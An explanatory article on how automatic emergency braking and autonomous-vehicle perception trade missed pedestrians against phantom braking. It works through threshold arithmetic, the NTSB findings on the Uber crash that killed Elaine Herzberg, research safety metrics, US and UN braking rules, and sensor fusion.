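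This kind of override may have contributed to the fatal Key Largo crash, but there is no sign that the driver had learned from earlier false alarms to press the accelerator.

NHTSA has not published figures on how many drivers switch these systems off or habitually override them. In its 2024 letter, the agency asked Honda which driver actions override the brakes, but not how often drivers take them. Complaints cannot supply these figures, because drivers who have switched the system off have no new false braking to report. If many drivers switched it off, complaints would fall even though the software had not improved and fewer cars had working automatic emergency braking.

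## Can a car be tuned to avoid both errors?

False braking annoys drivers, which gives carmakers a reason to raise the detection threshold, but the car then misses more people. Designers can trade one kind of error for the other, but no setting eliminates both unless the detector separates people from harmless things almost perfectly. The threshold also has no effect on some errors, including those that led to the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

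### One threshold, two error rates

Suppose a basic detector gives pedestrians an average score of 0.6 and harmless things, such as bins and bushes, an average score of 0.3. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds lie within 0.1 of their average. The curves overlap because a few dimly lit pedestrians score lower than a few bushes. An improved detector gives pedestrians an average score of 0.7 and scores harmless things as before. The table shows how often these two invented detectors go wrong.

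| Threshold | False alarms, as a share of harmless things | Pedestrians missed, basic detector | Pedestrians missed, improved detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.13% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.003% | 84% | 50% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's false alarms along the bottom of a graph and the pedestrians it detects up the side. The basic detector's curve runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, and changing the threshold moves the detector to another point on that curve. The improved detector's curve runs closer to the top left corner, where a detector would find every pedestrian and raise no false alarms.

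Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles*, use such a curve to explain why cars brake for nothing. They measure how well a car tells hazards from harmless things with a number called d′:

d′ = Z(correct braking rate) − Z(phantom braking rate)

Z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In their hypothetical example, a cautious car brakes for 99% of pedestrians at crossings, but also at 75% of empty crossings. A bolder car brakes for only 25% of pedestrians and at 1% of empty crossings. Both cars have a d′ of 1.65, so they are equally good at telling crossings with pedestrians from empty ones and differ only in their thresholds. In the table above, d′ is 3 for the basic detector and 4 for the improved one.

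Raising the threshold adds many more misses in some real detectors than in others. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate rose from 1.2% to 10.8% for Cascade R-CNN and from 12.6% to 52.2% for CSP. The comparison doesn't show how many false alarms the higher threshold removed. Detectors also use the scale from 0 to 1 differently, so a score of 0.5 from one may be stronger evidence than 0.5 from another.

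### When is braking worth the risk?

The best point on the curve depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path, C_miss the cost of hitting them and C_false the cost of braking for nothing. If the car keeps going, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, assuming that braking prevents the collision and costs nothing when the person is real. Braking is the cheaper choice when

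p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability that a person is present exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 1%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the vehicle and on who is nearby. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) looks at city buses, where harsh braking can throw standing passengers off their feet. Either error can also affect people behind the vehicle. Berge rode a bicycle simulator behind an automated car and stopped every time the car did, whether or not it had a reason. When the car failed to stop for a pedestrian, Berge kept going too. Berge was the only rider and had helped design the experiment, so the evidence is very weak, but it suggests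 that a follower may copy a miss as well as a false alarm.

A very low threshold would be unusable, even though the 0.1% figure seems to support one, because it would raise too many false alarms. A car that analyses 10 images a second analyses 36,000 an hour. Suppose each image contains one harmless thing. With a threshold of 0.3, the basic detector misses almost no pedestrians but raises 18,000 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces false alarms to about 49 an hour, but the detector then misses half of the pedestrians.

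The 0.1% is a probability, not a score, so it depends on how rarely a person is in the car's path. Suppose the car meets a real emergency once in 1,000 hours and, for simplicity, has only one image in which to detect it. Then only about one candidate in 36 million is a person the car must brake for. A score raises that probability to one in 1,000 only if it is 36,000 times as common among pedestrians as among harmless things.

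For the basic detector, that happens at a score of about 0.8. At that threshold, the car brakes for nothing about once every 100 hours and misses 98% of pedestrians. This is the best setting under the cost rule, yet the system would be almost worthless. One image does not give this detector enough evidence, so the software has to combine several.

### Waiting for confirmation

Suppose a detector produces a false box in 1% of images, or 360 an hour at 10 images a second, and the car may brake only after the same object has appeared in five images in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of five false boxes in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. The car would brake for nothing about once in 280,000 hours.

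Waiting for five detections in a row makes misses more likely. Five images take half a second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres. A pedestrian whom the detector finds in 90% of images has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being detected in all of the first five. Each failure restarts the count, so there is an 11% chance that the software still hasn't confirmed the pedestrian after a full second, when the car has travelled 11 metres.

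The designer could instead require a detection in any three of the last five images. More than 99% of such pedestrians would then meet the requirement within half a second, but the car would brake for nothing about once every five hours. The number of images required is effectively another threshold, with the same trade-off between missed pedestrians and false detections.

These figures are correct only if an error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more likely, but it usually does. When a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, the moon stayed in view, so waiting half a second would only have produced five images of it. Suppose false boxes still appear in 1% of images, but each has a 90% chance of reappearing in the next one. The 360 false boxes an hour then come in about 36 runs, of which about 24 last for at least five images. The rule therefore allows about 24 false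 alarms an hour, instead of one every 280,000 hours.

Misses also come in runs. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, those images may be consecutive, taken while she walks through a shadow. A rule that tolerates a few missed detections would not help in that case.

Waiting works well against errors that come and go, such as those caused by random noise in the image. When an object keeps looking like a pedestrian but isn't one, waiting helps only if the software uses the extra time to gather a different kind of evidence, such as whether the object moves through the image as a nearby object should.

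### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The car was a prototype driverless Volvo XC90 with a human operator who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was not at a crosswalk; the nearest one was 380 feet (116 metres) away, and signs directed pedestrians to it.

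Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and from what objects of that class usually do. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated anything in the "other" class as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

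Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. The table follows the data that the car recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Class | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
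| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room to steer around it; the software suppresses braking |
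| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Not recorded | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the software tracked her until the impact. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane each time it changed her class. Even the correct class might not have been enough, because the software did not by default predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

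Once the software recognised the danger, a measure against false alarms delayed braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if the car had to brake harder than 7 m/s², or increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car would only sound an alert and slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

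Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about being hit from behind. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the Uber. The NTSB doesn't say whether any of the Ubers had braked because of a false alarm.

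Some early accounts blamed the crash on this kind of tuning. Hackaday's *Fatalities vs False Positives* (2018) said Uber had turned off an emergency braking function that apparently came on too often. One contributor to *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, a discussion on Brad Templeton's blog, denied that an overly aggressive filter for false detections was the problem, but thought a one-second delay was almost certainly too long. The NTSB's timeline supports this view of the filter, because the software never discarded Herzberg as a false detection.

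The recorded speeds can also be used to estimate how much the one-second suppression of braking raised the impact speed. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have reached that point at about 17 mph (27 km/h) instead of 39 mph (63 km/h). But Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the impact was only 1.2 seconds away. With that limit, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph.

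The wrong predictions contributed more to the crash than the delay did. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. Braking that built up to about 5 m/s² would have stopped it in time, and the software would not have suppressed this because it was within both limits. The situation became an emergency only because the software had predicted for more than four seconds that she would stay out of the car's lane.

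Volvo's AEB might have prevented the crash, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software drove the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

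Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed ideal sensors. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. In the simulation, the brakes came on only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software had recognised the emergency. The more important difference was that Volvo's system, unlike Uber's, did not wait to brake, and the simulated car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear. Volvo's system could also warn the driver more than a second before it braked, because a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken emergency stop.

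Uber relied on the operator to prevent a crash when the software did not brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight stretch before the crash site.

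After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second suppression and let braking build up four times as fast. Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to prevent the collision.

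Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not led to more false alarms, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. This is the company's own account, and Uber had tested the new software only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at speeds up to 25 mph. It had also made many changes at once. But Uber's claim is what we would expect if better tracking had removed some of the errors the delay was meant to catch.

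### Is phantom braking just a badly set threshold?

In the Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated vehicle safety, says phantom braking happens when developers "do not set the decision threshold properly". Berge and colleagues see phantom braking as a drawback of a low threshold, which they think manufacturers probably choose for safety and liability reasons. They mention an automated shuttle that kept making emergency stops for tall roadside grass until someone cut it.

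This explanation works for borderline scores. A Tesla driver told the newspaper that his Model Y slowed from 25 to 15 mph for a plastic bag and released the brakes once the bag blew away. If the software scored the bag just above the threshold, a slightly higher threshold would have prevented the braking, but it could also have made the car miss a pedestrian with the same score. The newspaper also reports that Tesla recalled a version of Full Self-Driving in October 2021 after an update caused false alarms in its AEB. A badly chosen threshold could cause such a sudden change, but so could an error elsewhere in the update.

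A threshold does not explain a confident mistake, which the moon error may have been. It also does not explain many of the complaints in the same article about Teslas braking for oncoming lorries on two-lane roads. The lorries were real, and a good detector should give them high scores. The software more likely misjudged their position or predicted that they would cross into the Tesla's lane. Designers can also set a threshold for the predicted risk of a collision, but raising it would delay braking for a lorry that really was drifting across.

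Lowering the threshold cannot recover a person for whom the detector proposes no usable box. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that even at a threshold of 0, Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of pedestrians, about 2,300 people, and MGAN missed 15%. Some of these people may have had a badly placed box or shared one with someone beside them. Tracking might find some of them in the next image.

Herzberg's case doesn't fit the explanation either, since the software had detected her and was tracking her. Koopman added that other companies check different types of sensor against each other, and that without such a check it is harder to be sure an object is there. These checks can improve discrimination, the ability to tell a real hazard from a harmless thing, wherever the threshold is set.

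A car that can't reliably tell pedestrians from harmless things can make both errors at the same setting. EEJournal reports that organisations testing AEB found that some cars failed to brake, some braked for no apparent reason, and sometimes one car did both on the same day. At a threshold of 0.5, the basic detector in the table misses 16% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm for 2.3% of harmless things. Any other threshold makes one of these figures worse. The improved detector, at a threshold of 0.55, misses 7% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm for 0.6% of harmless things.

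Testers have to measure both error rates to tell whether a new version of the software is better or merely more cautious. The IIHS clothing tests did not measure both.

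## How should a missed pedestrian be weighed against a false alarm?

A miss is most serious when the person is in the car's path and the car has to brake immediately, and a false alarm is most serious when it causes hard braking at speed with another vehicle close behind. Most errors happen in neither situation, so counting errors is a poor way to measure safety. Researchers have proposed several ways to weight errors by their consequences, but they have not agreed how many needless stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian.

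### Perfect precision and a missed cyclist

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, evaluated a detector on a street scene containing nine objects. It found five of them and made no false detections, so its precision was 100% and its recall 55.6%, but the researchers gave it a safety score of 0. Two of the four objects it missed posed no immediate danger, while the other two, including a cyclist, were on a collision course with the car.

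The scene comes from a real recording, but Volk and colleagues raised the speeds to produce a collision. If the detector had found the cyclist and missed one of the harmless objects instead, its precision and recall would have been the same.

Their score starts with the average of two numbers. One is the mean overlap between the detected boxes and the true ones. The other is

accuracy = 1 − (misses + false alarms) / real objects

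which is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56, in this scene. They then predict where every object will go during the time the car needs to brake to a standstill, plus 10%. If a missed object would come too close, they multiply the score by a factor that depends on how bad the collision would be:

| Likely result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Little or no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
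| Death | 0 |

Suppose the mean overlap is 0.8. If the detector had also found the cyclist, the accuracy would be 0.67 and the average of the two would be 0.73. If the worst remaining miss could cause only minor injuries, the score would then be 0.55 instead of 0. This calculation leaves out further corrections for late detections and for inaccurate boxes on nearby objects.

The weighting can reverse how two detectors rank. On a simulated motorway, RRC found 4% of the objects and YOLOv3 found 23%, but RRC had the higher safety score, 0.19 against 0.14. Volk and colleagues explain that RRC found more of the objects that mattered for a collision. Both scores fall in the lowest band on their scale, which they label "high risk of fatality".

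The method is much less refined for false alarms than for misses. Its severity factors apply only to misses, so every false alarm lowers the accuracy figure by the same amount, whether it is a phantom pedestrian in front of a fast car or a false box on a distant wall. The middle values of the severity factors come from dividing the scale into steps, not from injury data.

### Counting only the pedestrians who are close

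Feifel and colleagues use a simpler weighting, based on how close the pedestrian is. They trained each of four detector designs 11 times, from different random starting values, and tested the 44 detectors on 2,549 pedestrians. Of the pedestrians, 348 were clearly visible and within the 22 metres that their emergency brake needs at 30 km/h. Another 1,269 were clearly visible but further away, and the rest were partly hidden.

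They calculate a miss rate for each group at nine thresholds, which allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image, and take the geometric mean of the nine rates. In the right-hand column below, only ghost detections (boxes unrelated to any person) count as false alarms. The figures are averages over the 11 detectors of each design.

| Design | Standard benchmark | Close pedestrians, counting only ghosts |
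|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

Distant pedestrians dominate the standard benchmark, so a developer who picks a detector by that score may not get the one that is best at finding people in front of the car. The detector MDLA-UP-34 came second on the benchmark but last on close pedestrians, while FPN-ResNet-50 rose from last to second. The uncertainty range for FPN-ResNet-50 on close pedestrians overlaps the winner's.

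Feifel and colleagues also looked for the highest threshold at which each detector missed as few close pedestrians as it could. At that setting, the best of the 44 detectors produced 0.48 ghosts per image. A car that analyses 10 images a second would produce about 17,000 ghosts an hour at that rate, before tracking removes any and the software checks whether they are in the car's way. Seven detectors missed one of the 348 close pedestrians even at a threshold of 0.01.

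Distance is only a rough measure of danger. Under a 22-metre limit, someone walking along the pavement 10 metres away counts as critical, while someone crossing the road 30 metres ahead does not. The limit also depends on speed, and at 50 km/h the same braking formula gives 45 metres.

### How hard would the car have to brake or swerve?

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, take speed into account by calculating what an error would demand of the car. If the missed object moves at a steady speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

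deceleration = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in on the object, R is the distance between them and t is the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The highest value during a miss is its Maximum Deceleration Rate. They rate anything below 2 m/s² as safe, 4 to 6 m/s² as critical and more than 6 m/s² as imminent danger.

The car might also be able to steer around the object. The sideways acceleration needed is

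sideways acceleration = 2 × y / T²

where y is how far the car must move sideways and T is the time left after the reaction time. They treat 5 m/s² as the limit of what a car can safely do.

Kaul and colleagues applied these measures to cars and trucks, but the same formulas work for a pedestrian. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h and a woman is standing in the middle of its lane. To pass her with half a metre to spare, the car must move about 1.65 metres sideways. The table shows how quickly the demands on the car rise if the detector reports her late.

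| Distance from the front of the car when first reported | Braking needed | Sideways acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 1.8 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| 15 m | 2.8 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 4.6 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |
| 6 m | 9.9 m/s² | 18.7 m/s² |

For false alarms, the measure is False Speed Reduction, which is the average deceleration from the same braking formula multiplied by the time the false object lasts. Values of 2.5 to 5 metres per second are rated critical, and anything higher is rated imminent.

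Their examples show that an error's duration can be misleading. In one recording, the software missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, yet avoiding it never required more than 2.4 m/s² of braking. In another, a phantom vehicle stayed in front of a car for 19 seconds. The braking needed to avoid it was mostly gentle, but added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). In a third, the software missed a vehicle in its own lane for 19 seconds, and the braking demand reached the maximum of 10 m/s². A gentle lane change of 0.5 m/s² would have avoided the vehicle if the next lane was free.

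False Speed Reduction measures disruption better than danger. One phantom lasted 12 seconds, required braking at 1.5 m/s² and scored 17.5 m/s. Another lasted 1.5 seconds, required braking at 6.4 m/s² and scored 9.5 m/s, although a driver close behind would find the sudden braking much harder to deal with. The car in the recording never reacts to the phantom, so the score is not a real loss of speed and can be higher than any speed the car could reach, as in the worst event, which scored 200 m/s (720 km/h).

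The severity bands also differ from NHTSA's assessment of phantom braking. Tesla owners typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (4.5 to 8.9 m/s). The bands would class that as critical or imminent, but NHTSA considered the hazard low.

When one system raises fewer false alarms but misses more cars, saying which is safer requires deciding how much phantom braking is as bad as one critical miss. On one set of recordings, AB3DMOT, which uses lidar, detected 36,239 phantom cars and missed 3,252 real ones, 696 of them critical. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, detected only 3,440 phantom cars but missed 3,865 real ones, 919 of them critical. Kaul and colleagues used the same score threshold for every system, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

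Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the severity thresholds. Many of the remaining errors are also harmless, because the check for possible collisions ignores lanes. In one set of recordings, about 90% of the missed cars rated as critical were not in the car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures to pick out errors for closer inspection, not to certify that a system is safe.

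### Safety-critical misses and ghosts

Three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance cameras, judge software by whether it correctly classifies the whole situation as dangerous or harmless (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*). In a safety-critical miss, the software treats a dangerous situation as harmless, and in a safety-critical ghost, it treats a harmless situation as dangerous. Software can produce a ghost without detecting an object that isn't there, for example by placing a real parked car in the wrong lane.

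In their model, a situation is dangerous if the car is too close to avoid a collision when other people do something that can reasonably be expected of them. For a pedestrian standing on a residential street, they allow for her accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second and then braking at the same rate. She could cover 50 centimetres in that time, so the car must be able to stay at least that far away from her.

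Who has priority also matters. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may proceed as if she will stay on the pavement, so failing to detect her is not a safety-critical miss. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake, and failing to recognise the danger is a safety-critical miss. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under the model.

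By this definition, Uber's software made a safety-critical miss in the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, because it detected her but kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's lane.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a ghost (a false detection) can be dangerous when the car is travelling fast and brakes hard with another car behind it. They set a single target for safety-critical misses and ghosts combined, a probability of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour, which is also their target for accidents that are the car's fault. They got this figure by dividing the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers, which they put at one per million hours, by 1,000.

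A car could meet a single target for total errors with almost no misses and some false detections, or the other way round, although a pedestrian hit at speed is likely to be hurt far worse than the occupants of a car hit from behind. For errors that affect only comfort, the model lets designers define mild, medium and gross mistakes and set a different permitted probability for each, but the paper does not propose any values.

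### What happened when researchers injected both errors

Another way to compare the errors is to cause them in a simulation and count the crashes. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, did this with a simulated car that had AEB and adaptive cruise control. Without injected errors, the car never crashed while following another vehicle on a highway.

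When the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, it crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. On average, it began to brake 0.6 seconds late. When the vehicle reappeared, the software treated it as new and started assessing the danger from scratch, much as Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

When the researchers inserted a false object instead, the car made an emergency stop or braked hard in 41.8% of highway runs. Most of these false objects lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The paper reports no collisions with them, as expected, because they were not physically there. The relevant risk is that another vehicle hits the car from behind. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, only that the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the affected runs.

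The results therefore suggest that losing a real vehicle is more dangerous than seeing a false one, but they do not show how much more dangerous. They also do not show how often either error happens on real roads, because the researchers decided when to inject the errors. The braking figures also need caution, because the paper gives 6.0 m/s² as the hardest emergency braking in normal runs but later reports that 4.8% of normal braking events exceeded 6.5 m/s².

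The simulated car used lidar, and the objects were vehicles, so the 27.3% cannot be applied to cameras and pedestrians. A gap of the same length could put a pedestrian at greater risk, because a car usually closes in slowly on a vehicle travelling in the same direction but approaches someone crossing the road at its full speed. At 30 km/h, the car gets 3.3 metres closer to the pedestrian in 0.4 seconds.

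One change to the braking software, requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames, cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. Another, slowing down whenever perception became unstable, cut highway crashes from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs but made journeys 6.8% longer. A slower car has more time to recover from a miss and does less harm if it brakes unnecessarily, so accepting longer travel times can reduce the harm from both errors.

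An error's effect also depends on which object it involves. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car met three other cars coming from a side street. Errors that hid a car or created a phantom one raised the odds of an accident about sixfold when they involved the first car and fivefold when they involved the second. When they involved the third, the odds fell to about a quarter of the normal level. The paper attributes this pattern to the speeds and positions in this scene. A fixed penalty for every miss or false alarm would therefore be wrong even at a single junction.

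### What safety rules test

The US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), FMVSS 127, includes tests for both missed pedestrians and false alarms. It will require all new light vehicles to have AEB that responds to vehicles and pedestrians. NHTSA published the final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, in May 2024.

NHTSA amended it that November. According to the Federal Register, the amendments clarified the requirements for warning lights and sounds and corrected an error in the test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. They were due to take effect on 27 January 2025, but NHTSA postponed them, to 20 March 2025 according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the amended rule.

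The pedestrian tests cover a range of conditions. In its final rule, NHTSA discusses the speeds of the car and the dummy, the part of the car's front that would hit the dummy, and the light. There are only two false-activation scenes. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which US federal regulations (eCFR) describe as a temporary cover for unsafe sections of road. In the other, it drives between two parked cars.

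A steel plate is a good test for radar, because metal returns a strong echo, but a weaker one for cameras. Neither test scene resembles the shadows, oncoming lorries and plastic bags that drivers have blamed for phantom braking, so a car could pass both tests and still brake needlessly every day. Adding scenes would help only up to a point, because there are far more kinds of harmless object than ways to cross a road.

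UN Regulation 152, which applies to cars and vans in many countries outside the United States, has a similar imbalance. It includes track tests with a pedestrian dummy that crosses in front of the car. It also requires systems to avoid braking when no collision is imminent, but manufacturers demonstrate this mainly through a design assessment that covers a short list of situations.

Simulations can include a much larger number of harmless situations. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports both error rates for a last-resort emergency braking system. When objects crossed the car's path, the system braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%) and in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases (1.1%). When a vehicle braked ahead, the simulation produced only 18 harmless cases, and the system braked in four of them (22%). With so few cases,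 the true rate could be anywhere between about 6% and 48%.

### How many hours without a failure are enough?

Small samples are an even bigger problem when the failure is rare. Suppose a car has a probability p of failing in any hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n hours without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system fails p times per hour on average, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

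The same rule works for images. Most of Feifel and colleagues' detectors found all 348 close pedestrians at their lowest threshold, but they might still miss up to 3/348, or 0.9%, of such pedestrians. For very small samples, the exact formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A car that stops for a dummy in all three runs of an IIHS test at one speed could still fail up to 63% of the time.

Under the rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the target of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of driving without a failure, or 90 billion miles at an average of 30 mph. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give 30 billion miles, based on 1 billion hours, which is too few for that confidence. A car that failed twice as often as the target would still have a 14% chance of driving 1 billion hours without a failure.

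If each car drives 300 hours a year, about as much as an average American driver, 10 million cars would need a year to cover 3 billion hours. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that any change to the driving software means starting again. They propose combining several independent sensing systems instead, so that each has a much easier target to meet.

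False alarms are much easier to measure than dangerous misses. A car that brakes for nothing once every 100 hours will do so about 100 times in 10,000 hours, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. A dangerous miss can happen only when someone is in the car's path, so most hours of driving do not test for it. If a real emergency occurs once every 1,000 hours, 10,000 hours contain about 10 of them. Even if the car brakes correctly in all 10, it could still miss up to 26% of people in emergencies. A developer who relies on ordinary driving can therefore show that a higher threshold reduces false alarms long before they can show how many more people the car will miss.

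## Would more sensors, maps or newer models remove both errors?

No available remedy removes both errors. Extra sensors come closest, because radar and lidar measure distance directly and often fail in different conditions from a camera. Maps of traffic signals work well against errors such as mistaking the moon for a traffic light, but do little to prevent missed pedestrians. In recent tests, models that answer questions about images still missed many objects and reported others that weren't there.

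| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Misses in glare, fog and darkness; false alarms from shadows and the moon | False alarms from bridges and metal plates |
| Lidar | Misses in darkness; false alarms from the moon and from pictures | False alarms from fog or spray |
| Signal map | False signals, and misses of signals on the map | Misses of temporary signals; stops for signals that have gone |
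| Longer video | Misses of people who walk behind a vehicle; lookalikes far away | Braking for people who have left |
| Vision-language model | Mistakes that need context, such as traffic lights on a lorry | Objects missed or invented because of a bias in the answers |

### What radar and lidar measure

Radar uses radio waves and lidar uses laser pulses, and both calculate distance from the time an echo takes to return. A laser pulse returns from a real traffic signal 33 metres ahead in about 0.2 microseconds, but the moon returns no echo the sensor can detect. Lidar also measures shape, so although it cannot read a stop sign pictured on a billboard, it can show that the picture is part of a much larger flat panel.

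Both sensors supply their own illumination, so they can find a person in dark clothes on an unlit road. But lidar records far less detail than a camera. If its pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, about 44 of them land on a woman 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide who is 40 metres away. In the earlier example camera, she covers about 2,000 pixels at that distance. At 80 metres, only about 11 pulses land on her.

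This may be why lidar misses some small objects that a camera finds. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared a camera detector with a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a set of street recordings from Boston and Singapore. About 13.7% of the pedestrians and 14.2% of the bicycles were detected only by the camera detector, compared with 5.3% of the cars and 2.9% of the trucks. These detections were most common 10 to 30 metres from the car, where an emergency brake often has to act. Lidar still did better overall beyond 10 metres.

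Radar has more trouble with height. From a radar mounted in the bumper, a bridge 5 metres above the road and 100 metres ahead is only 2.6 degrees above horizontal. Many car radars cannot distinguish the bridge from a stopped lorry at the same distance. A metal plate in the road can also return a strong echo.

Designers can prevent false alarms from bridges and plates by making the software ignore stationary radar echoes, but then it may also ignore a stopped car or even a person crossing the road. Radar measures speed only along its line of sight, so someone walking straight across that line appears almost stationary once the car's own motion is subtracted.

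### Which sensor should win?

Suppose a camera misses 10% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, while a lidar misses 15% and raises a false alarm in 2%. If their errors are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, so

probability that both miss = 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%

The same assumption for false alarms gives 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. The car can brake when either sensor reports a person, or only when both do.

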